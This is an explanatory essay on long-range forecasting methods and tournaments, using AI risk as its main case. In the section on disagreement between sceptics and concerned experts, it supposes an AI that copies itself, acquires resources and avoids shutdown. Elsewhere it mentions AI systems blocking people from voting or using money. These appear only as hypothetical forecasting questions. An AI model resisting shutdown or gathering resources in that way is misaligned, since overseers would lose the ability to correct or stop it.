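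American intelligence agencies have kept lists of warning signs, such as large troop movements, since the early 1960s. Scoblic and Tetlock think question clusters improve on these lists. Precise wording stops analysts from arguing afterwards about what counts as "large", and questions that could disprove a scenario make analysts less likely to notice only the evidence in its favour. A varied set of questions also limits the damage from any one unreliable sign.

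None of this helps if the specialists choose the wrong signs, and people are poor judges of what will matter. A study of almost two million State Department cables from the 1970s found that diplomats often misjudged the historical importance of events they reported. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) adds that journalists ignored the 2012 paper describing CRISPR, the gene-editing technique that later won a Nobel Prize. In *The Only Winning Move*, an interview about his work, Scoblic acknowledged that users of clusters may look for the wrong thing or give a sign too much weight. He thought it was even worse to do the exercise badly and believe it had been done well.

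### Signs of AI replacing office work

Tetlock's main example at EA Global was a scenario in which AI severely disrupts white-collar employment by 2040 or 2050. Specialists had suggested events that people might expect to see early on if this scenario were unfolding.

| Sign | What happened |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beats the world Go champion in 2016 | It beat Lee Sedol, a winner of many world titles, by four games to one in March 2016 |
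| Driverless Uber cars carry paying passengers in Las Vegas in 2018 | They did not. Uber halted road tests that March after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona |
| A medical version of IBM's Watson beats the best diagnosticians in 2018 | It did not |
| Software automates half of US accounting jobs by 2020 | It did not, and the country still had more than a million accountants and auditors |

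Tetlock said AlphaGo's win made the scenario a little more likely, but overall the future was arriving more slowly than some people had expected in 2015. This was a fair reading of the list, since three of the four signs had not appeared.

It looks less convincing in 2026. Some of the signs appeared later than expected. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened fully driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in October 2020, and AI systems have since outscored doctors on difficult test cases. More importantly, the list did not include large language models, through which AI entered office work. These models learn from huge amounts of text and can now draft documents, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Google researchers published the design behind them in 2017, and OpenAI released GPT-3, an early large model, in 2020, so the technology was advancing quickly in the same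 years that the missing signs suggested slow progress.

If specialists set a date too early, they can ask the same question again with a later date. But they could not have learned about language models from questions about taxis or accountants. It is too early to judge the scenario itself, because its dates are still 14 and 24 years away.

### Working out the odds

Tetlock's second example was widespread autonomous robotic warfare by 2025. Specialists gave a ratio of 2.0 to an unmanned combat aircraft beating a human pilot in a simulated dogfight by 2020, and 2.5 to Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot Atlas completing an army land-navigation course untethered by the same year.

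The first event happened in August 2020, at a trial held by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. An AI pilot from the company Heron Systems won all five simulated dogfights against an experienced F-16 pilot. Suppose the scenario's probability was 10 percent beforehand, which is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 2.0 gives odds of 2 to 9, or 18 percent. Had Atlas also finished its course, multiplying again by 2.5 would have given odds of 5 to 9, or 36 percent.

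The second multiplication is valid only if the signs are independent once one knows whether the scenario is coming. Signs of the same future will tend to occur together, and that alone does not invalidate the calculation. But if both events depended on the same advance in computer chips, for instance, the second would be weaker evidence than its ratio implies. If the two always occurred together, the probability would stay at 18 percent.

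There is no public record of Atlas completing the course, and the ratio of 2.5 is not enough to work out how much its failure should change the probability. Suppose specialists thought the robot had a 50 percent chance of success if autonomous warfare was coming and a 20 percent chance if it wasn't. The chances of failure would then be 50 and 80 percent, a ratio of 0.625, and failure would lower the probability from 18 to 12 percent. If the chances of success were instead 5 and 2 percent, the ratio for success would still be 2.5, but the chances of failure would be 95 and 98 percent, and failure would leave the probability at about 18 percent. Similarly, the missing signs in the white-collar example are strong evidence of slow progress only if the specialists thought them likely on the fast path.

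### Who checks the ratios

The likelihood ratios are the weakest part of the method. Specialists supply them, and Tetlock said the results depend on how accurate those specialists are. In the same conversation, he said that specialists are good at generating questions but that he was "not so sure they're good at generating the answers". A likelihood ratio is an answer, and nobody can score it until the distant question is settled. Even then, one outcome isn't enough to tell whether the ratio should have been 2 or 3.

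The autonomous-warfare scenario may never be settled, although its deadline has passed. By 2025 Russia and Ukraine were using enormous numbers of drones, some of which could steer themselves to a target at the end of their flight, but people still chose most of the targets. The scenario was much less precise than the near-term signs, and the question didn't include the definitions needed to decide whether this was "widespread autonomous robotic warfare."

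Small errors in the ratios also compound. Starting from 10 percent, five independent signs with a ratio of 2.0 raise the probability to 78 percent. If the true ratio for each is 1.2, the correct probability is 22 percent.

People already make these judgments without stating them, which is the best argument for writing the ratios down. Anyone who saw the dogfight result as a step toward robot wars was assuming a ratio above 1. Once specialists state a ratio of 2.0, a critic can propose 1.1 instead, because the AI knew the exact position of both aircraft, which no real pilot does. Both sides can then see how much of their disagreement comes from that one event. Researchers could also try the method on scenarios only a few years away, where they would soon learn whether the signs with high ratios were the right ones.

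### Finding informative questions

In the meantime, researchers can measure how much a sign would change people's minds. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), who worked with Tetlock at the Forecasting Research Institute, did this in *Conditional Trees* for the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They counted any fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction.

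Researchers interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. After estimating the risk of extinction, interviewees named events that had at least a 10 percent chance of happening and would change that estimate substantially. They usually gave a series of increasingly strong signs for three dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. A conditional tree is a diagram of such a series, with a new probability of extinction for each way the events could turn out. The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 precisely worded questions, then asked eight sceptical superforecasters and 11 worried experts to study a short list more closely.

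They ranked the questions by value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to change their belief. A sign scores well if it has a real chance of happening and would change that belief a lot if it did. Scores run from 0 to 100 percent, where 100 percent is the value of learning for certain whether extinction will occur. A probability *p* carries an uncertainty of −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*), and the score is the share of this uncertainty that the answer would remove on average.

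One superforecaster, for example, put the risk of extinction at 0.1 percent but would have raised it to 10 percent if, by 2030, AI systems were preventing large numbers of people from voting, travelling, or using their money or the internet. The question scored 25 percent, even though the superforecaster gave that event only a 0.5 percent chance.

Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews scored nine times as high on average as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. For later dates, the gap was even larger but could have been due to chance. The websites were an easy benchmark, since hardly anyone there had written questions to help assess the risk of extinction. The top scores also depended heavily on a few strong opinions. The question about people losing access to voting and money averaged 3.6 percent across the eight superforecasters, but without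 the one who gave it 25 percent, the average would have been about 0.5 percent.

Experts and superforecasters also tended to find different signs informative. One question was whether the world would still lack a highly capable and aligned AI system in 2070, with "aligned" meaning that it reliably does what people intend. This question scored 14.7 percent with the six experts who answered it and 0.4 percent with the superforecasters. Even people who knew the experts well couldn't predict which signs they would value. The researchers had colleagues stand in for the experts when choosing the short list, and added a few low-ranked questions at random as a check. One of these, about AI systems buying goods and services on their own, ranked second among the experts' questions for 2030.

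A high score shows what would change someone's mind, which may not be what precedes a catastrophe. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking from 2030 whether participants revise their estimates as they said they would. That would test whether participants are consistent, but they could do as they said and still all revise in the wrong direction. Their estimates also change for other reasons. Between the main survey in July 2023 and a follow-up in 2024, one superforecaster's estimate rose from 0.1 to 0.4 percent and another's from 1 to 4.2 percent.

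In 2026 RAND and the forecasting site Metaculus published a method called integrated strategic forecasting, which builds on Scoblic and Tetlock's article and uses value of information to choose questions. Teams write scenarios, identify the forces behind each one, and list the signals those forces would produce. They turn the most informative signals into forecasting questions and use the results to update the scenarios. When an answer surprises them, they reconsider how they broke the scenario down. That step might have helped with the white-collar list, where three signs failed to appear. The questions cover only what the team thought to ask, so someone also has to watch for other developments.

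### A disagreement that near-term signs barely reduce

Near-term signs might also help people who disagree about the distant future, if they can agree in advance on what would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried this with Tetlock in an adversarial collaboration, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The collaboration followed the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest in which specialists and superforecasters disagreed sharply about AI.

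The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The 11 concerned participants were all specialists, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement. For eight weeks in 2023, they read, debated and looked for events by 2030 that would change their estimates of the risk that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

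The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Persuasion explains only part of that fall, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the growing attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap.

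One of the study's best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics, who wanted demonstrations rather than theoretical arguments, said they would worry more if this happened, and concerned participants said they would worry less if it didn't. But by the participants' own forecasts, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by only about 5 percent, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

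Bayes' rule helps explain why the effect is so small. Moving from 0.12 percent to 20 percent takes a likelihood ratio of about 200, equivalent to nearly eight independent signs that each double the odds. If both groups agree that a sign doubles the odds, the sceptics go from 0.12 to 0.24 percent and the concerned go from 20 to 33 percent, which leaves them further apart in percentage points. A sign can bring the groups together only if it affects them differently, as the METR question does. Most of the signs that mattered to one group mattered much less to the other. The concerned group cared most about progress in aligning AI, and the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and AI systems that tried to gain power.

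The groups were much closer on longer horizons. Both gave about a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the median sceptic gave a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being, and the median concerned participant gave 40 percent. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report the same pattern from two studies in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (*Risk Analysis*, 2025). According to the abstract on Wharton's *Philip Eyrikson Tetlock* page, neither side changed its long-term estimates, but the difference between them shrank as the questions moved from 2100 to 2500 and beyond.

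Much of the dispute is therefore about timing. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. A few uneventful years before 2030 should make someone who expects 2045 doubt that date, but someone who expects 2450 would predict them anyway.

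## Tournaments for questions that cannot be scored in time

Forecasting tournaments work because people know that someone will soon check their answers. That incentive weakens when the question is whether AI or an engineered disease will kill a large part of humanity by 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments also give forecasters little reason to think carefully about very small probabilities, and don't reward anyone for asking good questions, explaining forecasts well or working out which policies would help.

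### Four gaps and their proposed remedies

The Brier score barely distinguishes one small probability from another. If the true chance of a disaster is 1 percent, a forecaster who says 0.1 percent is penalised no more on average for the error than someone who says 50.9 percent when the true chance is 50. Under logarithmic scoring, which the three researchers recommend, the average penalty for underestimating the disaster is almost 90 times the penalty for the error at 50 percent. They rejected deliberately penalising underestimates of a disaster more than overestimates. That would encourage forecasters to exaggerate, and they thought policymakers should decide how cautious to be after seeing unbiased forecasts.

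To find better questions, they proposed the conditional trees that McCaslin and colleagues later tried out. They would rate each question by taking the gap between forecasters' average estimates of the catastrophe's probability if the answer is yes and if it is no, then dividing it by how much forecasters disagree within each case. For AI risk, a question about whether the Red Sox win the World Series would rate close to zero. One weakness of the measure is that a question also rates highly if forecasters all agree on what its answer implies about the risk and are all wrong.

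Organisers would reward explanations according to how much they improve readers' forecasts. Suppose a reader raises a forecast from 30 to 50 percent because of an argument. If the event happens, the reader's Brier score improves by 0.24 and the writer gains credit. If it doesn't happen, the score worsens by 0.16 and the writer loses credit.

Forecasts on policy questions can also confuse a policy's effects with the conditions that prompt it. A forecaster asked about COVID-19 deaths with and without a mask mandate might predict more deaths with the mandate only because governments are more likely to impose one in a severe epidemic. Tournaments can avoid this by asking what would happen if the policy began immediately and nothing else changed. Subtracting that forecast from the ordinary one gives the policy's estimated effect. But nobody can check the estimate, because only one of the two outcomes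 can be observed.

### Rewarding people for predicting each other

Reciprocal scoring is meant for questions like these. Organisers divide skilled forecasters into two separate teams and reward each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. They can pay the rewards within days, even if the question is about 2100. They hope that the best way to predict what careful people will say is to work out the right answer.

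In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) use an example about pandemic deaths over the next century to explain how this could go wrong. Three forecasters can each say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious work. They win a prize if they all match, whichever answer they give. The low-effort answers stop being safe once everyone knows that at least one forecaster always does the work and that careful work leads to one answer. The method therefore depends on recruiting people with reputations to protect.

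Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested it in June 2021 on ten questions about the end of that month, covering COVID-19, share prices, oil, the weather and earthquakes. They randomly divided 1,284 online participants into three groups. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third, the control group, had no incentive to be accurate. On the main measure, the median error was below the control group's average error by 0.53 standard deviations in the accuracy group, 0.52 in the matching group and 0.34 in the control group itself, where a few very bad forecasts raised the average. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the accuracy group did slightly better than the matching group.

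That is good evidence for horizons of under four weeks. In a second study, in the summer of 2020, two teams of accomplished forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. Their rankings of the policies were very similar, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020. But their combined median forecasts of deaths were far too low. The forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the country reported almost 379,000. The forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, and almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September.

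Reciprocal scoring can't penalise an error that everyone shares. The mathematical model behind it assumes that each forecaster's information is noisy but centred on the truth. If everyone's information is wrong in the same direction, reporting it is still the best strategy, and nobody loses any money. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledged in 2022 that agreement between teams may reflect "shared misconceptions".

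They still expected the method to slow the loss of accuracy at long range, because people who expect prompt feedback might think harder. Their paper roughly models the benefit by multiplying short-term accuracy by *d*^√*t*, where *t* is the number of years ahead and *d* is a guess at how well accuracy lasts. They set *d* at 0.75 for ordinary scoring, which leaves 40 percent of short-term accuracy at ten years and 13 percent at 50. For reciprocal scoring they set it at 0.9, which leaves 72 percent at ten years and 47 percent at 50.

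Earlier warnings also give governments more time to act, so the researchers multiplied accuracy by a second curve that rises with the horizon. By this calculation, forecasts are most useful 5 to 10 years ahead under the first assumption and 20 to 40 years ahead under the second. Nobody has measured *d*, so these numbers are only illustrative. The researchers suggested treating humanity's survival as a series of challenges lasting 5 to 10 years each, and being wary of very long-range forecasts however organisers score them.

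### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute put several of these ideas into practice in a tournament held between June and October 2022. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. The institute chose the superforecasters for their accuracy on short-range forecasts and the experts for their knowledge of fields such as AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics.

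Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams drawn from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. Organisers promised rewards for accuracy on questions they could score soon, and used reciprocal scoring for distant ones. They also rewarded explanations that helped other people. Participants forecast both AI test scores for the next few years and human extinction by 2100, so the institute could later check whether people who did well on the near questions held particular views about the distant ones.

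In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger said that the tournament asked about extinction and catastrophe separately. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster gave a 2.1 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.38 percent chance that it would cause extinction by then. The median AI specialist gave 12 percent and 3 percent.

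Four months of discussion did little to narrow the gap, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. The paper, which Tetlock co-wrote, contains his most direct statement from that year on why the argument stalled. The researchers thought the result would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence impartially, but less so if people look for confirmation of their views when there is little risk of an embarrassing score. Those most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

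This fits Tetlock's finding in his first project that accuracy fell fastest when "hedgehogs", his name for experts who explain events with one big theory, made five-year forecasts in their own field. But the pattern doesn't show that the worried participants were wrong. Someone who expects AI to be fairly harmless in 2024 and very dangerous by 2060 should also make ordinary short-range forecasts and extreme long-range ones.

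### Whether near-term accuracy shows whom to trust

By mid-2025 the institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. It published the scores that September and summarised them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to the outcomes that occurred.

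| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the olympiad question, the median superforecaster had expected AI to reach gold-medal standard in 2035, and the median specialist in 2030. Both groups were wrong, but specialists had given the actual outcome nearly four times the probability that superforecasters had.

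All four results reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so they may amount to a single surprise. If they do, the evidence favours the specialists by only about 2 to 1 or 4 to 1, depending on which result is used. If the results were independent, multiplying their ratios would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1.

Specialists also did worse on climate technology, where they expected faster progress than superforecasters did. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The AI and climate specialists were largely different people, but a general tendency to expect fast technological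 change would explain why specialists did better on AI and worse on climate technology.

In 2022 Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock bet that superforecasters would win such tournaments, but so far they have not. Across all the settled questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that always predicts no change, or one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

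The most important result for long-range forecasting was that the correlations between participants' near-term accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero. People who had predicted the previous three years well were roughly as worried about 2100 as people who had predicted them badly.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because three years of scores might be too noisy to identify the best forecasters. With 169 people, chance alone can easily produce a correlation of up to about 0.15 in either direction. If luck accounts for 70 percent of the differences in accuracy, a true correlation of 0.25 between skill and views on risk would appear as about 0.14, too small to distinguish from zero. Many of the settled questions were also about unlikely events that didn't happen or trends that continued, which gave skilled forecasters little chance to stand out.

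The overall score may also measure the wrong skill. It combines AI with bioweapons, nuclear weapons and energy, so it is weak evidence of who understands AI. Even someone who predicted AI test scores perfectly would still have to judge whether people can control the systems that achieve them. Skill may also become visible only over longer periods. In the 1988 and 1997 nuclear forecasts, specialists did no better than the base rate at five years but clearly better at ten. So far, near-term accuracy has given no reason to prefer the superforecasters' estimates of AI risk to the specialists', or the reverse, but the 2025 results don't prove that it is useless as a guide to long-range judgment.

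The institute expects the next large group of answers in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and specialists 9 percent. If he has, the result will favour the specialists by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence.

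### Asking again every few months

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, surveys people repeatedly over three years. It includes computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Its questions cover dates from the end of 2026 to 2100.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median expert predicted it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, METR reported that one of Anthropic's models had reached 3.1 hours.

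The same survey was the first to repeat an earlier question, which asked how important a technology AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, experts' average rose over nine months from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Superforecasters also no longer expect slower progress than experts. The median superforecaster and the median expert both gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

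Revisions like these can be used to check forecasts before the outcome is known. People who use information well shouldn't be able to predict which way they will next change their minds, because if they could, they would already have made the change. Over many questions, the squared changes in their probabilities should on average add up to the fall in uncertainty, measured as *p*(1 − *p*). Suppose someone goes from 50 percent to 70, back to 50 and up to 70 again. The squared changes add up to 0.12, but uncertainty has fallen by only 0.04. One such case could be bad luck, but the same pattern on most questions would show that forecasters were overreacting to news. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock proposed this kind of check in 2022. A single repeated question provides far too little data for it. The panel's averages rose, but participants moved in both directions, with 15 percent raising their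 forecast by more than one level and 11 percent lowering it by more than one.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts for forecasts under different assumptions about AI progress, using the 2022 tournament's definition of a catastrophe. The median expert gave a 2 percent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow up to 2030, and a 10 percent chance if it is rapid. That difference is about as large as the gap between superforecasters and AI specialists in 2022, which suggests that beliefs about the speed of AI progress could explain much of such a disagreement, though the two studies had different participants.

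*Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the survey of June and July 2026, which covered the benefits of AI. The median expert expected American life expectancy, now 79, to reach 85 by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid. At most one of those forecasts will ever be scored, because AI progress cannot be both slow and rapid.

The panel has also had difficulty with questions that ask people to predict each other's answers. In one, the institute asked what share of panellists would say at the end of 2030 that progress had been "rapid", and the average expert answered 23 percent. The institute first reported this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. But someone could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23 percent of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected the wording after readers of its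 launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, pointed out the mistake in November 2025.
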